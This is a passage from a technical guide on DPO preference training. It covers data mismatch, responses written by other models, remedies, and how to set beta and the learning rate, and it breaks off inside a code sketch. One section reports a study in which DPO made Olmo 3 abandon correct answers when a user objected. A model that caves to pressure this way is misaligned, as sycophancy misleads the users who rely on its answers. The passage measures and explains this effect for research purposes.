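The second half of the theorem depends on a special case. In the counterexample, the reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. The KL penalty then prevents RLHF from producing it, while a DPO policy can give it a probability of 0.9 and still minimize the loss. Real language models don't assign a probability of exactly zero to any response unless someone blocks certain tokens. If every response has a nonzero probability, we can always construct a reward function that leads RLHF to the same bad policy, as in the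 example above. This is why Swamy and colleagues could prove that the two methods have the same optima.

The theorem also doesn't determine which minimizer a training run will reach. If the policy in the example has a separate adjustable score for each response, the DPO gradient raises the first score, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged, so gradient descent never goes near policy B. When the margin reaches 1.10, the probabilities are 0.68, 0.23 and 0.09, the same as the RLHF optimum when the third response's reward is halfway between the other two.

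A neural network uses the same parameters to score every response, so an update on one pair can raise or lower the probability of any other response. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The problem can therefore occur in practice, though a toy experiment doesn't show how often it does in language models.

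### The SafeRLHF experiment

Xu and colleagues then looked for the same weakness in a real model. They used SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as the preferred one when both were safe, and the safer one as preferred otherwise. They started with Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses are quite different from those in SafeRLHF. The helpfulness score in the table is relative to a model released by SafeRLHF's creators.

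| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs where both are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |

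SFT on the dataset's safe responses brought the reference model closer to the preference data, and the share of safe responses after DPO rose by 16.4 points. Some of that gain may have come from the SFT itself, since imitating safe responses makes a model safer even without DPO.

Iterative DPO reduces source shift and policy drift because the model generates new responses in each round and the latest model becomes the reference model for the next round. The share of safe responses was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three.

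PPO reached 99.5% from the mismatched Alpaca model without any of these repairs, which is good evidence that the mismatch hurt DPO in particular. But repairing the mismatch did not close the whole gap. Iterative DPO stayed far less helpful than PPO in every round, so something besides old data or data from other models was also limiting it.

### Gains from pairs that other models wrote

DPO can improve a model despite source shift, even when the responses come from weaker models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining preferred responses lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

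Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale on the 8-billion-parameter SFT model behind Tülu 3. The original recipe used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of judgements by GPT-4o. They kept the prompts but used no judge, and had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write every preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write every rejected response. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks.

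*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of models, applies the same method with a wider gap, pairing responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B. It reports that SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered the model's score on every evaluation, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

Geng and colleagues argue that DPO can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than the model's own. In the three-response example, this requires the network to generalize from the rated pair to the unrated response. If the pair contrasts careful with careless work, an update may favour careful work in other responses too, and then it matters little that another model wrote the pair.

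In one of their controlled experiments, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81, making nearly every word a heading. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 1.1. DPO had learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, but the data set no limit on the change.

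The direction can also be the wrong one. When one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected response, any habit that distinguishes the two models helps to predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. If the models show some feature at rates $p_c$ and $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at that feature identifies the preferred response with accuracy

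$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that. In pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the larger model's response was longer 82% of the time. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting could perfectly separate the preferred and rejected answers to mathematics problems.

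Curci and colleagues found that these shortcuts were associated with worse results. They took the preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, which was built with many models and an AI judge, and regenerated the responses using single pairs of models. Training on the original data raised the OLMo model's average score by 4.8 points. Training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average, even though the policy ranked their training pairs far more accurately.

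The original dataset had both a judge and more varied writers, so the team also tried using responses from nine models without a judge. For three of the four trained models, the gain was larger than with a single pair of writer models but much smaller than with judged data. Evidently, it helps both to vary the writers and to judge each pair of responses individually.

These results are hard to reconcile with the success of Geng and colleagues, who also used single pairs of models. The studies differ in the models they trained, the prompts and the benchmarks. A developer can't assume that a pair of models used to generate responses for training one model will work as well for another.

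Bad results with borrowed data can also have causes other than the data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on a set of Olmo 3's preference pairs at first left the model worse than its SFT checkpoint. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the experts was still running with settings meant for earlier training stages, and it changed the top choice of expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism off, the top choice changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO improved response quality while preserving reasoning.

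### Sycophancy after Olmo 3's DPO stage

DPO can also make a model more likely to give up a correct answer under pressure, even when its benchmark scores improve. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, then objected with lines such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the later reinforcement learning stage.

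Nothing in the preference data appeared to train the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn of conversation, and a search found 11 in which a user corrected a fact. An AI judge found agreement with the user slightly less often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

Much of the effect comes from which models wrote the data. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred responses in nearly half of the pairs, was 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. DPO on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, produced a rate of 0.6%. The other large part of the dataset, where GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 models, had less than half the effect of the full dataset. Across 15 further DPO runs, each with responses from a different pair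 of models, the log of the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

DPO's own formula suggests how this could happen. If model $C$ writes all the preferred responses and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the two models' probabilities. Putting that reward into the closed-form solution gives

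$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At a beta of 0.1, if $C$ is twice as likely as $R$ to write a response, the optimum multiplies that response's reference probability by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, before rescaling. Real runs stop long before this optimum, but training moves the model toward it. The optimum reflects every difference between the two writers, including differences nobody wanted the model to learn and differences that don't show in a single response.

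The experiments covered only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of pressure. The test also used only questions that the models first answered correctly, so it can't show whether the model with a rate of 0.6% would admit a real mistake. The reversed labels are still strong evidence that the choice of writers caused the change, because both runs used the same prompts and responses.

### Checks and remedies, in order

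The easiest check is to measure how likely the preference data is under the reference model. DPO needs these log-probabilities anyway, so a developer can compute and inspect them before training. They should be averaged per token, because totals depend heavily on length. The developer should also sample a few hundred responses to the same prompts from the reference model and compare their averages with those of the dataset. If the model's own responses average −0.4 per token and the preferred ones −0.5, the match is close, but an average of −2 for the preferred responses would mean that they are very unlike the model's own.

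Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, built such a check into a method for models that read images. They kept a pair only if both responses were likely enough per token and the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model fell within a set range. At the start of DPO training, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. The paper overlooks this when it argues that DPO can't learn from very unlikely preferred responses because the implicit reward becomes infinite and the gradient vanishes. A low log-probability is therefore a reason to test the data on a small run, and the Olmo 3 results show that throwing out all foreign data without testing it would be a mistake.

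A developer with several candidate responses to a prompt can choose the ones that suit the model. For each prompt, Tiwari and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect response, in each case the one with the highest average log-probability under the large model that generated them. The GRPO run had already recorded these log-probabilities. Responses with a high probability under the large model usually had a high probability under the student models too, though the agreement was weaker across model families.

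If the preferred responses are good but unlikely under the model, the next step is to run SFT on them, then DPO with the new SFT model as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their first experiments, and it helped in the SafeRLHF experiment. Tiwari and colleagues ran SFT on problems that the large model always solved, then DPO on problems that it solved only sometimes, from easy to hard. On average, this matched the usual approach of generating new solutions with the finished large model. The extra SFT changes the reference model, so any stored reference log-probabilities must be recomputed.

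SFT is the wrong remedy when the preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by nearly 8 points in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, and SFT on translated data lowered scores by up to 11 points in the work of Zhang, Basirat and Elliott. So it is worth evaluating the model after SFT and before DPO. If the scores have dropped, the developer can go back to the earlier checkpoint and run DPO from there, either on the same pairs or on pairs the model generates itself.

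A project that collects preferences over time can remedy policy drift by training on recent batches, as Meta did with DPO for Llama 3. Annotators compared responses from two of the several models Meta had deployed for annotation. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far. The split makes sense because a reward model benefits from a wide range of good and bad responses, while DPO works best on responses close to the current policy's. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs lose much of their value when the policy trains on them at the wrong time. How often to generate new pairs depends on the cost of labelling.

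The next step is to filter the pairs, which can help a lot. Djuhera and colleagues scored five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, its ranking matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's errors, but others involve nearly identical responses that teach the policy little. Meta dropped pairs in which annotators had marked the preferred response as only slightly or marginally better. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and sometimes better.

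A filter can also create prompt shift. Djuhera and colleagues first kept only pairs with clear prompts, high-scoring preferred responses and labels that matched the reward model's scores. The Llama model trained on the remaining 170,000 pairs did worse at coding and at following checkable instructions than the one trained on TuluDPO, the largest of the five datasets. The filter had removed too many examples of some tasks, so the researchers added back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning. The final set was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but the model trained on it had an overall average of 56.0, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. Similarly, in the SafeRLHF experiment, removing pairs where both responses were unsafe improved both scores, but removing pairs where both were safe took away the only comparisons labelled for helpfulness.

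Filtering does not help when the problem is spread through the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, but the rate did not fall. They recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the responses, for example by having a judge pick responses from a large pool of models. Tülu 3's original data came from such a pool, and the model's sycophancy rate fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the responses with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate more than doubled. A developer who plans to use only two models to write responses should first test both for unwanted habits, since a large difference between them is likely to affect the trained model.

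The last remedy changes the loss and leaves the data alone. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This gives a pair less weight as the policy becomes less likely to write its responses. In the worked pair from the start, where the log-ratios were +1 and −4, the weight is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. These weights can vary enormously because each is a product of probability ratios over hundreds of tokens, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but it should take the smaller.

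The weighted version of DPO was tested on Llama 3.2 3B. In summarization with a beta of 0.01, it held steady or kept improving throughout training, while most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, it beat the preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for standard DPO. Part of the effect resembles early stopping, because the average weight shrinks during training and makes the updates smaller.

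Importance weights are best suited to correcting for policy drift. The formula assumes that the reference model generated the responses in each pair. If another model did, the correct denominator is that model's probability for each response, which a developer using a public dataset often can't compute. Weighting also can't make up for responses missing from the data. In the three-response example, the weight on the only pair is 0.59 for policy A and 0.04 for policy B, so training nearly stops once the policy has drifted to B, and nothing in the loss moves it back.

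## Setting beta and the learning rate

A developer using DPO has to choose beta and a learning rate. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO worked well with almost no tuning. They used a beta of 0.1 in most experiments and 0.5 for summarization. Others have since published settings from 0.001 to 5, and in one sweep the standard value of 0.1 left the model much worse than before training. Beta is hard to choose by intuition because it both determines how far the labels should move the policy and multiplies the loss gradient, much as a learning rate does.

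### The target margin

Suppose many raters compare the same two responses and 75% prefer the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards give that same probability, so $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.75$, where $m$ is the margin. Solving for the margin gives

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \frac{1.10}{\beta}$$

The target is 11 at a beta of 0.1 and 110 at 0.01, so a lower beta requires a larger change from the same labels. This matches beta's role in RLHF, where a lower value reduces the penalty on each unit of KL divergence.

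A margin of 11 means that the preferred response has become about 60,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. The margin is a sum over tokens, so a large total can come from small changes to each token. If the whole change came from a rejected response of 200 tokens, each of its tokens would become about 5% less likely on average, or 42% less likely for a margin of 110.

With only one label per pair, the loss has no finite optimum at any beta, but beta still controls how quickly the sigmoid weight in a pair's gradient shrinks as its log-ratio margin grows. The weight falls to 1% at a margin of 46 when beta is 0.1, and at a margin of 460 when beta is 0.01.

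In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes through the data, a very long run, and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. These rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

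They then capped $\beta m$ at 3.8 or less, with a lower cap where the reference model was uncertain. A pair that reaches the cap stops contributing gradient. With the cap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. After a single pass, the cap had removed only 39 confident errors, so developers who stop after one or two passes would avoid most of the damage without it.

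### Giving the margin a finite target

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to solve the problem of the missing optimum. Its loss for one pair is

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, so the gradient widens any margin below that and narrows any margin above it. If raters disagree, the target shrinks. When a share $p$ of them prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table gives the best margins for both losses at a beta of 0.1.

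| Raters who prefer the first response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

IPO's fixed target is a drawback when each pair has only one label, because the loss then trains toward the same margin whether the preferred response is far better or barely better. If the target is 5 and learning from other pairs raises an easy pair's margin to 20, the gradient lowering that margin is three times as large as the gradient that raised it at the start of training.

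Label smoothing also gives the margin $m$ a finite target. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 1 - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ and beta both at 0.1, a pair with a single label has a target margin of 22.

### Beta as a multiplier on the gradient

The DPO loss changes with the margin at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

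At the start of training, $m$ is 0 and the rate is $-\beta/2$, so cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first gradient ten times smaller. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate to get each update, so cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten would shrink the first step by the same amount.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, confirmed this on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The size of the first gradient divided by beta stayed constant to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of beta.

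The two roles of beta work against each other. A low beta sets a distant target and also slows the policy's movement towards it. To predict the result, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient above falls below a tolerance $\tau$. The tolerance is a rough stand-in for gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ equal to $\tau$ gives the margin at which training stops:

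$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If beta is below twice the tolerance $\tau$, the gradient is under the tolerance from the first step and the policy should hardly move. Above $2\tau$, the stopping margin rises quickly, peaks at a beta of about $4.6\tau$, and then declines. With a tolerance of 0.0006, the formula gives a peak margin of 464 at a beta of about 0.0028. The margin falls to 275 at a beta of 0.01 and 51 at 0.1.

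Kruzhilov tested the formula by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference pairs, with plain SGD and a fixed peak learning rate. The measurements below come from held-out pairs, and the predictions use a tolerance of 0.0006.

| Beta | Predicted stopping margin | Measured average margin | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
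| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The measured margins are much smaller than predicted because the formula gives a ceiling for a single pair, while the measurements average over many pairs, most of which never get near that ceiling. The margins do follow the predicted pattern of a rise, a peak and a long decline. The position of the peak is weak evidence for the formula, since Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance from that position. The formula overstates the effect of very low beta values. It predicts that the policy will stay near the reference model at a beta of 0.001, but the policy moved farther than it did at 0.02, where the KL divergence was 0.29 per token.

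At this learning rate, the usual rule that a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model holds from 0.003 upwards, even with SGD. It therefore applies to a choice between 0.01 and 0.5. The peak is not a recommended setting, because it is the beta that moves the policy farthest, which may be much too far. The peak also depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's model, a higher learning rate lowers the tolerance, which shifts the peak to a smaller beta.

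### AdamW hides part of the effect

Most developers train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. If beta multiplies every gradient, it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Writing the gradient as $\beta h$, the update is roughly

$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta\,\bar h}{\beta\sqrt{\overline{h^2}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the bars mark running averages, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Beta cancels unless it is so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator.

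Kruzhilov estimated the beta at which that happens from the gradients in two sets of AdamW runs. At the start of training, updates fell to half their full size at a beta of about $7\times10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B and $10^{-5}$ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. In experiments consistent with these estimates, Qwen3-4B trained with AdamW learned normally at a beta of 0.001 but stayed close to the reference model at $10^{-6}$ and below.

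A developer using AdamW with a beta between 0.01 and 0.5 can therefore change beta without rescaling the learning rate. With SGD, dividing beta by ten requires multiplying the learning rate by ten to keep the first steps the same size. IPO needs the opposite correction because its first gradient is proportional to $1/\beta$.

### Why the loss can't choose beta

The DPO loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin. A margin of 50 at a beta of 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 5 at a beta of 0.1, although the policy has changed far more in the first case.

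Validation loss can be a misleading guide to these settings, because Kruzhilov found pairs of runs with similar losses but very different KL divergences. In one pair, Qwen3-4B was trained on UltraFeedback with SGD, first with a beta of 0.01 and then with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. The two runs' validation losses differed by no more than 0.005 from the end of the first pass onwards. By the end of training, however, the KL divergence per token was 0.81 in the first run and 0.28 in the second, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about ten.

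Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by beta and subtracting a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}$$

The best policy for a given beta stays the same, but every run starts with a loss of 0 and a gradient of the same size. Runs that move the policy by different amounts then have visibly different loss curves. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the change trains better models. With learning rates adjusted to match, eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference from standard DPO on AlpacaEval or IFEval. The change mainly helps people who use SGD or want to read the loss curves of a sweep, though a lower loss doesn't prove that a model writes better answers.

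### What a larger beta does to one pair

Researchers disagree about the direction of beta's effect. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *β-DPO* that lower values give more aggressive updates. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SP²DPO* that larger values give stronger updates and smaller values tie the policy more closely to the reference model.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on how far training has gone. This table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the margin, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, for a single pair.

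| Margin | Beta 0.03 | Beta 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.0007 |

At the start, the larger beta pulls ten times as hard as the smaller one. Their pulls are about equal at a margin of 10. At a margin of 20, the larger beta's pull is almost zero, while the smaller one's has fallen by less than a third. In general, a small increase in beta strengthens the pull on a pair while $\beta m$ is below 1.28, which corresponds to an implied preference of 78%, and weakens it above that.

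If every pair has the same beta, AdamW removes most of the early difference between high and low values but leaves the later one. Lower values then look more aggressive, as Wu and colleagues describe, because the pairs keep contributing to the gradient for longer. If pairs in the same batch have different betas, AdamW can't cancel the differences, since it works only on the combined gradient. A pair with a beta of 0.3 then has ten times the initial influence of one with 0.03, as He and colleagues intend.

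### Varying beta by batch or by pair

Wu and colleagues argue that the best beta depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data, where both responses are often reasonable. They made a second version in which a small SFT model wrote all the rejected responses, so the gap in quality was larger. On the original pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with a larger gap, a higher beta helped.

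They attribute the second result to overfitting at low beta. This probably happened because one small model generated every rejected response, so a low beta let training keep moving the policy away from that model's typical patterns for longer.

Their method adjusts beta for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the usual value of beta, typically 0.1. $\bar M$ is the batch's average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, and $M_0$ is a running average of $\bar M$ over earlier batches. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the adjustment. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch whose average difference is 0.4 above $M_0$ gets a beta of 0.12 instead of 0.1. The calculation uses numbers that DPO already produces, so it adds almost no computation.

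Wu and colleagues considered a separate beta for each pair but found that it could make training unstable. They also filtered out pairs whose reward difference was far from the average, because such pairs may be mislabeled or too easy to teach the model anything. They reported improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models of three sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

He and colleagues do set beta for each pair, but they fix it before training. Language models read every pair in UltraFeedback and estimate how large the difference between the responses is and how confident they are that the label is right. Both estimates lie between 0 and 1, and beta is

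$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{magnitude} \times \text{confidence}$$

A pair with a dangerous answer and a safe one might get a magnitude of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9, which gives a beta of 0.25. A pair with a debatable difference in style might get 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a beta of 0.06. Both papers assign larger betas to pairs with larger gaps, but Wu and colleagues do it to make updates more cautious, while He and colleagues do it to make them stronger.

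The results give little reason to prefer this to an ordinary sweep. He and colleagues compared it with standard DPO at the best single beta for each model, chosen from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Tuned single beta | Default per-pair beta | Best per-pair version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
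| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | Not reported | 31.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default version combines three annotator models with three prompts each. He and colleagues report its results on three models, and it trailed the tuned single beta on all of them. The best version beat the tuned single beta on two of four models, but they chose it from several combinations of annotator and prompt by its score on the same benchmark. Random per-pair betas did worse than the default version, so the annotations carried some useful information. But the annotations required nine model calls per pair, or about 540,000 for the whole dataset, to replace a sweep over three values of beta.

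### Comparing published settings

A beta of 0.1 is still the usual starting point, and Meta used it for Llama 3. Training runs with a very different beta usually also use a different kind of data or a different loss.

Tülu 3 used a beta of 5 with length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log-probability terms by its length and so puts beta on a different scale from standard DPO. For 300-token responses, a beta of 5 is equivalent to a standard beta of about 0.017 (5 divided by 300). The equivalent is 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.005 for 1,000 tokens. If a preferred response has 300 tokens and a rejected one has 100, a given change in the rejected response's log-probability counts three times as much as the same change in the preferred one's. A developer who copies a beta of 5 into standard DPO, or 0.1 into the length-normalized version, will get a very different run from the one intended.

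A beta of 5 has also worked better than 0.1 in standard DPO, but on unusually noisy labels. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on arithmetic problems that the model already solved every time. For each pair of correct responses, the model itself judged which was better, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of a much larger model. Performance was measured as the share of harder problems that the trained model solved at the first attempt.

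| Beta | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.06% |
| 0.3 | 6.50% |
| 0.5 | 8.75% |
| 2 | 12.81% |
| 5 | 13.56% |

The model scored 10.63% before training, so the standard setting cut its score by more than half. SFT on correct answers reached 14.62%, more than DPO at any beta. A large beta probably helped by ending training early. At a beta of 5, a margin of 1 reduces the sigmoid weight on a pair to under 1%, so the policy can barely fit arbitrary labels.

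Under this explanation, a lower learning rate or a single pass through the data might have protected the model just as well at a beta of 0.1. The experiment tested neither, since all five runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and four passes. Hiss and colleagues see their result as consistent with the Tülu 3 setting, but they used the standard loss and Tülu 3 did not. In the same units, the Tülu 3 beta was hundreds of times smaller than theirs.

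In a mathematics experiment, the runs with very low betas reached the highest peak accuracy. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from stronger models. They first tested betas of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, paired respectively with learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$ so that the first steps would be of similar size. Peak accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 80.9%, 80.3% and 78.3%, respectively. The run with the lowest beta then collapsed, while the other two stayed stable.

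They conclude that a higher beta makes training more stable but limits how good the model can get. The learning rates make this hard to judge. They trained with AdamW, which should remove most of beta's effect on step size. If it did, the model trained at a beta of 0.1 changed far more slowly than the others, and its low peak may be weak evidence about beta's effect.

Their second comparison is more informative because they tried several learning rates at two of the betas. The best learning rate was $2\times10^{-7}$ for both, which fits Kruzhilov's account of AdamW. Peak accuracy was 82.3% at a beta of 0.001 and 81.2% at 0.01. When they retested the best configuration at 0.001 with 16 answers per problem instead of 4, it scored 81.3%, so the lower beta's lead is about as large as the difference between two measurements of the same configuration.

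As beta approaches zero, Kruzhilov's rescaled loss becomes $-m/2$, which rewards widening the margin at the same rate however wide it already is. Xu, Peng and colleagues also tried training without beta, using a length-normalized version of this loss and no reference model. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ the model scored 81.7% on MATH-500, slightly above tuned DPO, but at $10^{-6}$ it collapsed. Multiplying the term for incorrect solutions by 0.8 prevented the collapse and raised the average over five benchmarks from 47.7% to 48.3%. A developer can therefore do without beta, but has to tune the learning rate and the weight on rejected responses instead.

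These experiments contradict the claim that DPO needs almost no tuning. The defaults worked in the original experiments, where the reference model had learned to imitate the preferred responses and the pairs had reasonably reliable labels, but the same beta was harmful with the arithmetic pairs. The Tülu 3 developers' scores with length-normalized DPO also varied widely between settings, even on UltraFeedback. DPO still has fewer important settings than PPO, and each trial takes less compute.

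### PPO's KL weight

Tuning beta, the KL coefficient, is also important for PPO's performance, as Ivison and colleagues found and the early Tülu 3 tests suggested.

In PPO, beta is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of KL divergence. If a developer doubles every reward score, beta must double too, or the penalty will have half its previous weight relative to the reward. DPO has no separate reward scores to rescale, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the reward scale through the probabilities of the labels. A PPO coefficient of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to a DPO beta of 0.05 only if the reward model's scores keep their original scale. Many PPO systems normalize rewards, so their coefficients can't be compared directly with DPO's beta.

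Kruzhilov expresses the relation as $\beta = \lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient in RLHF and $s$ measures how noisy the raters are. Noisier raters push observed preferences towards 50%, so recovering the same policy from their labels requires a smaller beta. The formula describes the optimum with plentiful labels, where the noise averages out. With one label per pair and several passes, DPO can memorize the noise. A larger beta limits this, which would explain why it worked better on noisy labels in the arithmetic experiment.

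A poor choice of beta or learning rate is easier to notice with PPO. PPO already computes the log-ratios of its own rollouts for the KL penalty, so the developer can track KL divergence at every iteration. With offline DPO, the developer has to sample responses separately to measure it.

### A sweep over both settings

Before starting a sweep, the developer should check whether the training code sums or averages log-probabilities and which optimizer it uses, since both affect what a given beta means. For AdamW with standard DPO and all weights trainable, a reasonable grid is

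| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Beta | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-7}$, $5\times10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ |

LoRA usually needs higher learning rates; Hiss and colleagues tried values from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. If the labels are very noisy, the search grid should also include betas of 1 and above.

All twelve combinations should be tested, because the best learning rate at one beta may be too high or too low at another. Each run can make one pass over a random quarter of the pairs, so all twelve together take about as much compute as one run of three passes over the full dataset. Every run should complete its own learning-rate schedule and save a few checkpoints.

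The next step is to measure KL divergence. It must be averaged over responses sampled from the policy at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. Log-ratios on the preference pairs can't replace this measurement because they cover only responses in the dataset. This sketch uses the `token_logps` function from earlier.

```
total, n_tokens = 0.0, 0
with torch.no_grad():
    for prompt in held_out_prompts:
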